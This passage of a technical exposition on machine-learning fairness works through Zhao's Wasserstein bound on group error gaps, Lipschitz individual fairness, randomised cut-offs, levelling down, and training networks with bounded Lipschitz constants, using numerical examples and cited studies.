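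This does not contradict Zhao's bound, which limits the gap in average loss to √2 · 0.02 ≈ 0.03. An error rate is the average of a loss that counts only wrong decisions, and that loss has no finite Lipschitz constant. A larger factor in front of W1 would not bound the gap in error rates either. With scores of 0.499 and 0.501, W1 would fall from 0.02 to 0.002, and the error rates would still be 100% and 0%.

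### Drawing the decision at random

The bound works again if the university uses a lottery, as Dwork and colleagues proposed, and admits each applicant with probability h(x). For an applicant who would graduate, the error is a rejection, which has probability 1 − h(x). For one who would not, the error is an admission, which has probability h(x). In both cases the chance of an error is exactly |h(x) − y|, so a group's average loss is also its expected error rate, and

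|error rate in group 0 − error rate in group 1| ≤ √(ρ² + 1) · W1(μ0, μ1).

In the example, the error rates become 51% and 49%. The predictions have to lie between 0 and 1, and the university can replace any that do not with 0 or 1, whichever is closer. This never moves two predictions further apart, so it does not raise ρ.

The lottery usually makes more mistakes than a cut-off. Suppose 70% of the applicants with a certain record would graduate, and h(x) = 0.7. A cut-off at 0.5 admits all of them and is wrong in 30% of cases. The lottery rejects 30% of those who would graduate and admits 70% of those who would not, so it is wrong in 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. If the predictions are accurate probabilities, the lottery's error rate can approach but never exceed twice that of the cut-off.

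### Error rates within one true label

With yes-or-no targets, two people with different targets are at least 1 apart in the joint space. If 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 would graduate, every coupling must pair at least 20% of group 0 with people in group 1 who have a different target, so W1(μ0, μ1) is at least 0.2, even if both groups have the same distribution of features.

We can avoid this by looking at each target separately. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with target 1 whom the university rejects, and the *false positive rate* is the share of people with target 0 whom it admits. Among people with target 1, the lottery's chance of an error is 1 − h(x), which depends only on the features and changes at most ρ times as fast as they do. Coupling the people with target 1 in one group with those in the other therefore gives

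gap in false negative rates ≤ ρ · W1(features of people with target 1).

The same holds for false positive rates and people with target 0. The factor is ρ instead of √(ρ² + 1) because the target no longer varies.

The earlier lottery for the six students, with ρ = 0.5, also reaches this limit. If all six would graduate, its false negative rates are 60% for the women and 80% for the men, and the gap of 20 percentage points equals 0.5 · 0.4. A cut-off at a school grade of 3.3 would reject one of the three women and two of the three men, which gives a gap of 33 percentage points.

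*Equalised odds* requires every group to have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate. The groups' overall error rates can still differ. If the false negative rate is 40% and the false positive rate is 10% in both groups, but 50% of one group and 30% of the other would graduate, the overall error rates are 25% and 19%.

### When few people are near the cut-off

A university that wants to keep its cut-off needs an assumption about where the predictions lie. Zhao assumes that their *density* is at most C, which means that no interval of width w contains more than a share C · w of a group. Let K be the largest height difference between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Zhao uses the inequality

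K ≤ 2√(C · W1),

where W1 is the distance between the two groups' predictions. At any cut-off, the height of a group's curve gives the share of the group that the university rejects, so K is the largest gap in rejection rates that any cut-off can produce. Zhao applies this to statistical parity. If we include only people with target 1, every rejection is an error, and the same inequality limits the gap in false negative rates.

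Zhao states the inequality without proof, but it follows from W1 being the area between the curves. Suppose the second group's density is at most C and, at some cut-off t, the first group's curve is higher than the second's by K. To the right of t, the second curve rises with a slope of at most C and the first never falls, so they cannot meet before t + K/C. The area between them contains a triangle with height K and base K/C, so W1 ≥ K²/(2C). If the second curve is the higher one, the triangle lies to the left of t. Either way, K ≤ √(2C · W1). This bound is 29% lower than Zhao's and requires a bounded density in only one group.

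A stronger assumption is that there is a *margin*, meaning that nobody's prediction is within s of the cut-off. Two predictions on opposite sides then differ by at least 2s, so at most a share W1/(2s) of the pairs in the best coupling can be on opposite sides. The gap is no larger than that share. In practice a few people will be close to the cut-off. If a share m of one group is within s of it, the limit on the gap becomes m + W1/s.

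The table compares the limits on the gap in false negative rates. W1 is the distance between the predictions for people with target 1.

| W1 | Lottery | Cut-off, density at most 1: Zhao's form | Cut-off, density at most 1: triangle argument | Cut-off, nobody within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.001 |

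With a bounded density, W1 must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the limit. Neither assumption helps in the example with scores of 0.49 and 0.51. Everyone in a group has the same score, so the density has no upper bound. The margin is only 0.01, which gives a limit of 0.02/0.02 = 100%.

Since the distance between predictions is at most ρ times the distance between features, Zhao also writes the limit as 2√(C · ρ · W1(features)). A less sensitive predictor lowers this limit on the gap if C stays the same, but C can rise as ρ falls. If the university halves every prediction, ρ halves, but the predictions now fall within half the range, so C doubles and the limit does not change. The limit should stay the same, because a cut-off at half the old value admits exactly the same people.

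### How much group metrics vary

Margins and densities also determine how reliable a measured gap is when the data change. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, point out that common group metrics are discontinuous because they count decisions, so standard bounds for Lipschitz functions do not apply. They propose an audit that computes the largest gap over all populations within a Wasserstein distance δ of the data, where people's features may shift but their targets and groups stay fixed.

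If nobody's features move by more than δ, only people within δ of the decision boundary can get a different decision. The error gap between groups can then grow by at most the share of such people divided by the population share of the smaller group. For example, if 2% of people are that close and the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, the gap can grow by up to 20 percentage points. For false negative rates, the groups are smaller because they include only people with target 1.

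Limiting only the average movement allows a few people to move a long way. For W1, the worst-case increase is proportional to δ if there is a margin and to √δ if there is none, the same square root as in Zhao's conversion. For the Wasserstein distance of order q, it is proportional to δ^q with a margin and δ^(q/(q+1)) without one. With q = 2 and δ = 0.01, these are 0.0001 and about 0.046, before constant factors that depend on the population.

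Ehyaei and colleagues tested how much three group metrics vary on eight datasets, which cover income, health, credit, bank marketing, law school and photographs of faces. They drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people. In one version of the test, they trained a new classifier on each sample, and in the other they trained one classifier and measured it on every sample. The metrics varied widely in both versions, especially on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity credit.

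Some of this variation is sampling noise. With 500 people in each group and acceptance rates near 50%, the measured difference between the groups will be off by more than 6 percentage points in about one in twenty samples. Accepting people by lottery would produce the same kind of variation, so the experiment does not show how much of the instability comes from the cut-off.

In a second experiment, Ehyaei and colleagues trained 10,000 support vector machines on samples of 1,000 HELOC applications and computed the worst-case gap for δ = 0.01 and q = 2. It was usually higher than the gap in the full dataset. Auditors need this because a gap measured on one sample can easily be too low. The researchers also prove that, for large enough samples, the worst-case gap is at least as high as the true gap with high probability.

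Retraining changes the model as well as the sample. Mangold and colleagues bound how much this can change a group's accuracy. Their *confidence margin* is the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for any other answer. They assume that a person's margin changes by at most L times the distance between two models, where L may differ from person to person. A decision can then switch between right and wrong only if the size of the margin is no larger than that limit. If 3% of one group and 10% of another have such small margins, the groups' accuracies can change by at most 3 and 10 points, and the gap between them by at most 13. In general, a group's accuracy can change by at most the distance between the models times the group's average ratio of L to the size of the margin.

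Mangold and colleagues use this result to compare models trained with and without differential privacy. The result compares two models on the same group, whereas Zhao's bound compares two groups under the same model.

### The dispute over lotteries

A lottery can give opposite decisions to two applicants with identical records. Under the Lipschitz condition, they are treated equally because they had the same chance, but the unlucky one may disagree. Mangold and colleagues note that randomised models may be unusable where people expect deterministic decisions.

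One reply is that a cut-off is also arbitrary for people close to it. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, argue that small changes in a score should never change a person's chances dramatically, because such changes may come from imprecise measurement or human error. This is a good argument for a lottery among applicants whom we cannot reliably distinguish using the data, but not for rejecting a clearly stronger applicant at random.

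Even when a lottery makes the decision, the chance of acceptance can jump between similar people. Small and colleagues start from a method that Hardt, Price and Srebro published in 2016, which achieves equalised odds with two cut-offs for each group. It rejects people below the lower cut-off, accepts those above the upper one and gives everyone in between the same chance. In their example, which uses US credit scores, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.

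Small and colleagues replace the fixed chance with a curve that rises continuously from 0 to 1 between the two cut-offs. In their tests, this removed the jumps with almost no loss in performance. On the credit data, accuracy for white applicants was 82.42% with the fixed chance and 82.44% with a curve made of straight-line segments, and equalised odds still held almost exactly. Results on COMPAS scores were similar.

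The resulting Lipschitz constants are finite but not always small. With straight-line segments, one point on the credit score could change the chance of a loan by up to 4 percentage points for white applicants and 22 for Black applicants. For white women in the COMPAS data, the slope of one curve reached 51 percentage points per point of score. The method also keeps a single hard cut-off for the group whose scores predict least well at the chosen error rates, so the jump remained for Hispanic applicants in the credit data and African-American men in the COMPAS data. Because each group has its own curve, two people from different groups with the same score can have different chances. Small and colleagues accept this by counting only people in the same group as similar.

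They suggest that future work look for curves that leave the fewest people to chance. But a curve that rises from 0 to 1 over w points must have a slope of at least 1/w somewhere. If w is 20, for example, the chance must rise by at least 5 percentage points per point somewhere. Narrowing the range in which chance decides therefore raises the minimum Lipschitz constant.

The university can answer the objection more directly by drawing one cut-off for everybody. If it picks T at random between 0 and 1 and admits all applicants with h(x) ≥ T, each applicant still has probability h(x) of admission, but identical applicants always get the same decision. Two applicants get different decisions only if T falls between their predictions. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies this and another way of turning a randomised classifier into a deterministic one, with fairness guarantees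 that apply to the family of classifiers from which the deterministic one is drawn.

However, one draw can be very unfair to a group. If everyone in one group has a prediction of 0.49 and everyone in the other has 0.51, the gap in false negative rates is zero in 98% of draws and 100 points in the other 2%. The gap at any cut-off T is the vertical distance between the groups' cumulative curves, so the average gap over all values of T is the area between the curves, which is the W1 distance between the groups' predictions. This average is at most ρ · W1(features), but the university uses only one T, and the gap at that T can be much larger. Separate lotteries keep the actual gap close to its expected value when the groups are large, but they treat identical applicants differently.

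*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) uses random cut-offs for people who can raise their scores at a cost. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and applicants find it worthwhile to raise their scores by up to 0.1. An applicant at 0.41 raises their score and is accepted, while one at 0.39 doesn't try. The decision now jumps at 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the cost applicants incur jumps there too. Zuo and Khalili prove that, under a condition on how the score depends on the features, any fixed cut-off that accepts some people and rejects others violates the Lipschitz condition for both decisions and costs.

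Their solution is to limit the density of the random cut-off. If the density is at most L, a small change in an applicant's score changes her chance of admission by at most L times as much. Expected costs also change gradually if L is low enough. A linear program then finds the most accurate distribution of cut-offs within the limit. The model assumes that applicants respond to the cut-off actually drawn, so the university would have to announce it early enough for them to act.

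Zuo and Khalili tested this on 5,000 simulated credit records and 18,692 law student records. In the table, the slope is the largest difference in chances between two people divided by the distance between them. The F1 score measures accuracy, and its best possible value is 1.

| Data | Cut-off | Largest slope | F1 score | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Fixed | 4.42 | 0.986 | 0.016 |
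| Credit | Random, density at most 1 | 1.00 | 0.986 | 0.016 |
| Credit | Random, density at most 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.975 | 0.026 |
| Law school | Fixed | 3.16 | 0.680 | 0.350 |
| Law school | Random, density at most 1 | 0.56 | 0.587 | 0.433 |
| Law school | Random, density at most 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.545 | 0.309 |

The slopes for fixed cut-offs are finite only because the test data contained no two people arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of the jump. Randomising reduced accuracy slightly on the credit data but considerably on the law school data. Zuo and Khalili find no direct relationship between individual fairness and the gaps between groups. On the law school data, the gap between racial groups rose from 0.350 to 0.433 with the first random cut-off and fell to 0.309 with the stricter limit. These results are compatible with the bound on false negative rates, which is only an upper limit.

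## Why a smaller constant need not mean a smaller gap

Lowering ρ always lowers Zhao's limit on the error gap, but the gap itself can rise, as it did in going from the sloped predictor to the flat one.

Suppose an employer predicts how many more items a worker finishes per hour than a beginner. The only feature x is experience in years. In group 0, which the employer began to hire a year ago, experience is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 year. In group 1 it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 years. Each year of experience adds three items per hour in both groups, so the target is y = 3x. The predictor h(x) = ρx adds ρ items per hour for each year of experience.

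With ρ = 3 every prediction is right. With a smaller ρ, a worker's loss is (3 − ρ) · x. Average experience is half a year in group 0 and one year in group 1, so the error gap is (3 − ρ) · 0.5. To find the distance between the groups, we pair workers at the same percentile. The paired workers differ on average by 0.5 years in experience and 1.5 items in output, so W1(μ0, μ1) = √(0.25 + 2.25) ≈ 1.58.

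| ρ | Average loss, group 0 | Average loss, group 1 | Error gap | Zhao's bound | Sharper form, 0.5ρ + 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.24 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.5 |

As ρ falls from 3 to 0, the bound falls from 5 to 1.58 and the gap rises from 0 to 1.5. The limit on ρ stops the predictor from following a relationship that holds equally in both groups. The resulting error grows with experience, and group 1 has more experience. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns more generally that a uniform consistency rule can restrict predictions for some subgroups more than for others.

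The gap rises as ρ falls even when the predictor can predict more than zero for a beginner, which h(x) = ρx cannot. Suppose the employer picks the most accurate predictor that each ρ allows, giving both groups equal weight. The predictors are then 3x for ρ = 3, x + 1.33 for ρ = 1 and the constant 2 for ρ = 0, and the gap rises from 0 to 0.56 to 0.83.

A lower ρ does shrink the gap if the predictor depends on an irrelevant feature. Suppose every worker's output is 3, regardless of experience, and the employer predicts 3 + ρx. The loss is ρx and the gap is 0.5ρ, which falls from 1.5 to 0 as ρ falls from 3 to 0. Zhao's bound falls here too, so the employer cannot tell from a falling bound which of the two situations she is in.

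### The floor at ρ = 0

At ρ = 0, the factor √(ρ² + 1) is 1, so the bound equals W1(μ0, μ1), which is 1.58 here. Limiting sensitivity cannot reduce the bound further, because a constant prediction usually fits one group's targets better than the other's. In this example, group 0's outputs run from 0 to 3 and group 1's from 0 to 6.

| Prediction for everybody | Average loss, group 0 | Average loss, group 1 | Error gap |
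|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

All five predictors have ρ = 0 and treat everyone identically, yet the gap ranges from 0 to 1.5. Predicting 0 or 6 for everyone produces a gap equal to the sharper limit, which at ρ = 0 is the distance between the groups' target distributions. Predicting 3 for everyone closes the gap, but the employer can find that value only if she knows how output varies in each group.

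### The price in accuracy

The target distributions also determine how much accuracy a limit on ρ must cost. The argument starts from Zhao's theorem on statistical parity, that the two groups' average losses e0 and e1 must add up to at least the W1 distance between their targets. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so going from one group's targets to the other's by way of the predictions cannot be shorter than going directly:

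W1(targets 0, targets 1)

≤ W1(targets 0, predictions 0) + W1(predictions 0, predictions 1) + W1(predictions 1, targets 1).

One possible coupling pairs each worker's target with her own prediction, and its average distance is the group's average loss. The outer two terms are therefore at most e0 and e1. Under statistical parity the middle term is zero, which proves the theorem.

For a predictor with Lipschitz constant ρ, the middle term is at most ρ times the distance between the groups' features. So, with or without statistical parity,

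e0 + e1 ≥ W1(targets) − ρ · W1(features).

For the employer, the right-hand side is 1.5 − 0.5ρ.

| ρ | Lower limit on e0 + e1 | Lowest sum that any predictor with this ρ achieves | Sum for h(x) = ρx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.67 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.50 | 4.5 |

The limit is exact at ρ = 3 but too low for the smaller constants. To reach it at ρ = 0, the constant prediction would have to lie between the two groups' targets at every percentile. The targets are 0.3 and 0.6 at the 10th percentile and 2.7 and 5.4 at the 90th, so no single number lies between both pairs. For the six students in the earlier sections, the sloped predictor meets the limit exactly, because its average losses add up to 0.2 and the limit is 0.4 − 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2.

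The inequality also implies that a predictor that is perfect for both groups needs a ρ of at least W1(targets) / W1(features), which is 3 for the employer. Anyone who wants to impose a smaller constant can first estimate this ratio to see how much combined error the limit will force on the two groups.

Zhao also proves that under statistical parity the average loss over the whole population is at least the smaller group's share times W1(targets). If group 0 makes up 10% of the workforce, this lower bound is only 0.15, although the two groups' losses still add up to at least 1.5. The overall loss can be close to 0.15 only if nearly all of the error falls on the small group.

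These results hold even if no perfect predictor exists, so e0 and e1 may include error that no predictor could avoid. Zhao also gives a lower limit on the avoidable error alone, but it subtracts twice the sum of the two groups' unavoidable errors. If the unavoidable error is 0.4 in each group and the best predictions are 1.5 apart, this limit is at most 1.5 − 1.6, which is negative and therefore uninformative.

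### Groups that barely overlap

Now suppose the workers in group 1 have between 5 and 6 years of experience, while group 0 still has at most one. The features are 5 apart and the targets 15 apart, so the two losses must add up to at least 15 − 5ρ, which is 5 when ρ = 2. The predictor 0.5 + 2x fits group 0 well, with an average loss of 0.25, but its average loss in group 1 is 5. A slope that is too shallow causes little error within a group whose members are all alike, but the error builds up over the long distance between the groups and falls on the group that the predictor fits less well.

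Allowing ρ = 3 makes a perfect predictor possible but does not guarantee one. A predictor could rise at three items per year up to one year of experience and fall at the same rate after that. It would be right for everyone in group 0 and too low by 27 items on average in group 1. Because the two groups' experience levels are far apart, the Lipschitz condition hardly restricts how their predictions relate. For such groups, Dwork and colleagues proposed keeping the condition within each group and dropping it between them. Zhao instead recommends changing the features to bring the groups closer together.

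### Equality by making predictions worse

When the employer replaces the perfect predictor with the constant 3, the error gap stays at zero, but predictions get worse for everyone except the few workers whose output is 3. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term *levelling down* for achieving equality by making results worse for a better-served group, and objects that this adds avoidable harm without directly helping the worse-off group.

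In practice, a measured gap can shrink without anybody being better served. Two studies show this, though neither involves a Lipschitz condition. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined a method that adjusts cut-offs to achieve equalised odds. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-served subgroup, and all subgroups lost roughly equally. Equalised odds requires error rates that are attainable for every group, so the group that is hardest to predict limits how accurate the predictions can be for the others. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta runs to comply with a legal settlement. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

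Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, work out when a smaller gap requires such a sacrifice. Features are *group-balanced* if each group has a lower error than the other under the decision rule that is best for it. Otherwise, apart from borderline cases, they are *group-skewed*. With balanced features, one can narrow the gap by moving from one group's best rule towards the other's, which lowers one group's error and raises the other's. With skewed features, the same group has the lower error under both rules, and beyond a certain point the gap narrows only if both errors rise.

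In one of their examples, a score of 0 or 1 matches the true label for 75% of one group and two thirds of the other. Following the score gives the lowest error rates for both groups, 25% and 33%. Suppose instead that a lottery accepts people with score 1 more often than people with score 0, and let ρ be the difference between their chances of acceptance. The error rates are then 50% − 25% · ρ and 50% − 16.7% · ρ. At ρ = 0.5 they are 37.5% and 41.7%, and at ρ = 0 both are 50%. In this example a smaller constant shrinks the gap, but only by raising both groups' error rates.

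In the journal version, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that reducing accuracy for both groups for the sake of fairness is justified if and only if the features are group-skewed. Here "justified" means only that the choice is optimal under some preference in a broad class, which includes caring about the gap before anything else. The 2021 paper takes no position on whether people should have such preferences, but cites an experiment in which 31% of subjects chose a more equal division of money that left both sides with less. The objection to levelling down is an objection to that preference, so the theorem does not refute it.

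### Noise that differs between groups

Features are often skewed because they are more informative about one group than another. Liang and colleagues mention research showing that SAT scores predict college grades better for high-income students than for low-income ones. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, give the example of credit scores, which are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups.

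Fallah and colleagues study linear predictors with squared loss, where one predictor must serve both groups. They prove that the features are group-balanced if the noisier group's extra noise variance is no larger than the loss added by using that group's best predictor on the other group. This condition always holds when both groups have equal noise. The employer's two groups have the same best predictor, 3x, so using it adds no loss in either group, and any difference in noise makes her features skewed.

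Suppose that, given x, the output has mean 3x and a variance of 0.5 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1. The average squared loss of h(x) = ρx is then 0.5 + (3 − ρ)²/3 in group 0 and 0.2 + 4(3 − ρ)²/3 in group 1.

| ρ | Squared loss, group 0 | Squared loss, group 1 | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 5.53 | 3.70 |

Lowering ρ to 2.45 closes the gap by raising both losses, and lowering it further opens a much larger gap in the other direction. If group 1 were the noisier one, the gap would widen from the start. A lower ρ doesn't remove any of the noise in either case. Removing the noise takes better data, and Liang and colleagues point out that new features can turn skewed inputs into balanced ones, which removes any reason to make both groups worse off.

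### Do individual and group fairness conflict?

Many researchers believe that a predictor usually cannot satisfy individual and group fairness at once. Xu and Strohmer (2024) make the most precise argument for this in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*. They use the group label to adjust existing predictions, achieving statistical parity with the smallest possible squared change. For two groups of equal size, this means averaging the groups' predictions at each percentile.

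If the employer starts from the perfect predictor, group 0's predictions run from 0 to 3 and group 1's from 0 to 6. After the adjustment, both run from 0 to 4.5. A worker with experience x now gets 4.5x in group 0 and 2.25x in group 1. The average loss is 0.75 in each group, so the rule satisfies statistical parity and accuracy parity, and the losses sum to 1.5, the lowest total possible under Zhao's theorem. But two workers with one year of experience, one from each group, get 4.5 and 2.25. The rule therefore violates the Lipschitz condition for every ρ, because the distance between these workers is zero and their predictions differ.

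Xu and Strohmer prove that this always happens if the original predictions lack parity and the adjustment covers every possible prediction in both groups. A partial adjustment does not help, since halfway the two workers still get different predictions, 3.75 and 2.63. Adding random noise that averages to zero does not help either, because the expected predictions still differ.

They also consider a looser rule, under which people less than ε apart must get predictions less than δ apart, so even identical people can get different predictions. If L is the largest change the optimal adjustment makes to anyone's prediction, two people who started less than ε apart end up less than ε + 2L apart. The optimal adjustment therefore satisfies the rule whenever L ≤ (δ − ε)/2. If δ is too small for that, a fraction (δ − ε)/(2L) of the adjustment can still be made. In the example L is 1.5. With ε = 0.5,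 measured between the original predictions, the rule allows full parity for δ = 3.5 and half of the adjustment for δ = 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and for these workers a δ of about 2.63 would be enough for full parity, though that is still a loose standard of similar treatment on a scale from 0 to 6.

A February 2026 review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues describes the two kinds of fairness as often mathematically incompatible. It repeats the argument about optimal adjustments, but adds that achieving parity "necessarily requires the transformation to depend on the sensitive attribute". That claim is too strong, because a constant predictor needs no group label, and neither do some predictors that are far from constant. For example, the employer could predict 3x up to one year of experience and 6 − 3x beyond it. Predictions are then uniform between 0 and 3 in both groups,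 so statistical parity holds, and the Lipschitz constant is 3. The groups' average losses are 0 and 1.5, which add up to Zhao's minimum.

The fold is a terrible predictor because it ranks the most experienced workers with the beginners, which is the folding that Räz warned about. It doesn't contradict Xu and Strohmer's theorem, which concerns the adjustment with the smallest squared change. The fold's average squared loss is 3, against 0.75 for that adjustment. So the two requirements can hold together, and Xu and Strohmer rule out only satisfying both with the smallest loss of accuracy. They exclude constant predictors from their notion of compatibility because nobody would want to use those either.

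Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two do not conflict in principle, and that both kinds of measure depend on a prior judgement about which differences between people result from injustice. If a college concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from group A by an average of 100 points, it can build a correction of that size into the similarity measure, as the second university does in Fleisher's example. If it concludes instead that the groups differ because of their members' own choices, it has little reason to demand parity. Binns thinks that apparent conflicts come from combining an individual measure based on one of these assumptions with a group measure based on the other.

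The employer's case partly supports this. Group 0 has less experience because the firm did not hire its members earlier. If the employer therefore compares workers by their percentile within their own group, the distance between x in group 0 and x′ in group 1 becomes |x − x′/2|. The adjusted predictions 4.5x and 2.25x′ differ by exactly 4.5 times that distance, so Xu and Strohmer's rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition with ρ = 4.5. They similarly describe the dispute as one between similarity relative to one's own group and similarity within the whole population.

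But choosing another measure does not remove the error. A worker with a year of experience produces three more items than a beginner in either group, and the adjusted predictions are wrong for both groups. Binns could answer that the target may reflect injustice, as graduation rates do when a college puts obstacles in some students' way. That answer is good for graduation rates but weaker if the employer needs to know how many items her workers will produce next week. Simple corrections also rarely produce full parity. Adding 100 points to every score in group A equalises the distributions only if they differ by exactly 100 points at every percentile. In the employer's example the groups differ by a factor of two, so no fixed bonus would make them match.

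Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, take a middle position. They accept that group fairness may unavoidably harm individual fairness, and say that whether this is acceptable may depend on how biased the data are. They also recommend allowing small differences between groups instead of requiring exact parity, which allows greater accuracy.

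Most of this dispute concerns statistical parity. Xu and Strohmer see little conflict between individual fairness and accuracy parity, provided that similarly qualified people have similar targets. The employer's workers meet that condition, and the predictor h(x) = 3x satisfies both kinds of fairness. With h(x) = x the gap is 1, because the employer has set ρ below 3, the value needed to match the relationship between experience and output.

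## Training and certifying a predictor with a small constant

The employer in the previous section could choose ρ directly because her predictor was a straight line. A neural network's slope can differ from one person to the next, so even finding its steepest slope is difficult.

### The product of the layer norms

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants and then usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the same constants to two people's values leaves the distance between them unchanged, and ReLU never increases it. A layer can therefore multiply a distance by at most the *norm* of its matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The product of all the layers' norms is an upper limit on ρ.

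Take a network with three layers that predicts a grade from two features.

| Layer | Output for inputs a and b | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2a and 0.5b, then ReLU | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5a and 2b, then ReLU | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6a + 0.8b | 1 |

The product is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. But the second layer undoes the first, so for positive features the network computes 0.6 times the first feature plus 0.8 times the second. That function has a Lipschitz constant of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Negative features contribute nothing to the prediction, so the slope never exceeds 1.

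The product is too high because no difference between people gets the maximum stretch in both layers. The first layer stretches the first feature, and the second layer stretches the other. With ten such pairs of layers instead of one, the product would exceed a million, but the predictions would not change.

ReLU can add to the excess. For example, a network can compute the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Both layers have norm √2, so the product is 2, but the slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude because only one of the two terms is active at a time.

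If a university used ρ = 4 instead of ρ = 1 in Zhao's bound, the factor √(ρ² + 1) would be 4.12 instead of 1.41, and the limit on the error gap would be almost three times as high as necessary. Better estimates take a lot of computation, and Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023) note in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* that global Lipschitz constants are difficult to compute efficiently for large networks.

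### Which constant the error gap depends on

A *global* constant covers every possible pair of people, while a *local* constant covers only people near a given person. The steepest slope among the pairs in a sample is easy to measure, but it can be smaller than the global constant and never larger. For the bent predictor described earlier, a sample of only David and Emil gives a slope of 0.5. Adding Frank raises the steepest slope to 1.5, which is the slope between him and Emil.

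The coupling proof of Zhao's bound requires an upper limit on the predictor's slope between the two members of every pair in the coupling. A global constant always provides this limit. A local constant provides it if the two members are close enough to fall within the same neighbourhood, or if the same limit holds around every point on the straight line between them, including points where there are no real people. In the second case, the small differences along the line add up to at most ρ times the whole distance.

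If the university only measures the slope for every pair in a coupling of two samples, the bound holds for the average losses in those samples. It may not hold for next year's applicants, who may include a pair with a steeper slope.

Some researchers leave out the steepest pairs to get a more stable number. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) calculate a slope for each pair, which is the difference between the two predictions divided by the distance between the two people, and report the 99th percentile. This is a reasonable summary of a predictor, but it cannot replace ρ in the bound. Among 1,000 people there are 499,500 pairs, so the measure ignores almost 5,000 of them. A coupling of two groups of 500 uses only 500 pairs, and all of them could be among those ignored. This is a real risk because slopes tend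 to be steepest between people who are close together, and the best coupling favours close partners.

### Limiting slopes during training

The product of norms may be a poor estimate, but it is easy to control. After each training step, the training program computes each layer's norm and, if it exceeds a set limit, scales the layer's weights down until the norm equals the limit. To guarantee ρ ≤ 0.5 with three layers, one can limit each norm to 0.79, since 0.79³ ≈ 0.49. The guarantee covers every pair of people, including those who appear in no dataset.

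It also works for a weighted similarity measure. If the measure is a Mahalanobis distance with weights W, multiplying each person's features by the square root of W turns it into a Euclidean distance. The network then takes the transformed features as input.

However, the limit can restrict the network more than the fairness rule requires. Suppose the university wants ρ ≤ 1 and starts from the three-layer example. The network already complies, but the product of its layer norms is 4, and scaling the weights down until the product is 1 would reduce the true constant to 0.25. Other weights with all norms equal to 1 could give the original predictions, so the loss of accuracy depends on whether training finds them.

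A *gradient penalty* discourages steep slopes directly. At each training example, it measures how fast the prediction changes as the features change. If this slope exceeds ρ, it adds the square of the excess, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the loss. It does not penalise layers that cancel each other out. The penalty encourages a small constant but does not guarantee one, because it applies only at the training examples. For example, a predictor that is flat around school grades of 3.0 and 3.4 but rises steeply between them would incur no penalty if the training data contained only those two grades.

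### Searching for the worst similar person

Two methods from around 2020 look for violations more actively: SenSR, by Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, and its successor SenSeI, by Yurochkin and Sun. For each person in the training data, SenSeI searches among all possible people within a distance ε for the one whose prediction differs most from hers. The search starts near her features and repeatedly changes them in the direction that increases the difference fastest, while staying within ε. The training loss also penalizes the average of the largest differences found. SenSR searches for similar people on whom the predictor has a high loss and trains the predictor on them. Both searches can miss the worst case, and Wicker and colleagues stress that such heuristics provide no formal guarantee.

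An average also does not show how many people are affected. If one person in ten faces a difference of 0.5 and the others face none, the average is 0.05, the same as if all ten faced 0.05. *SLIDE* (Kim, Ohn and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits the share of people whose largest difference exceeds a tolerance γ. With γ = 0.1, that share is 10% in the first case and zero in the second.

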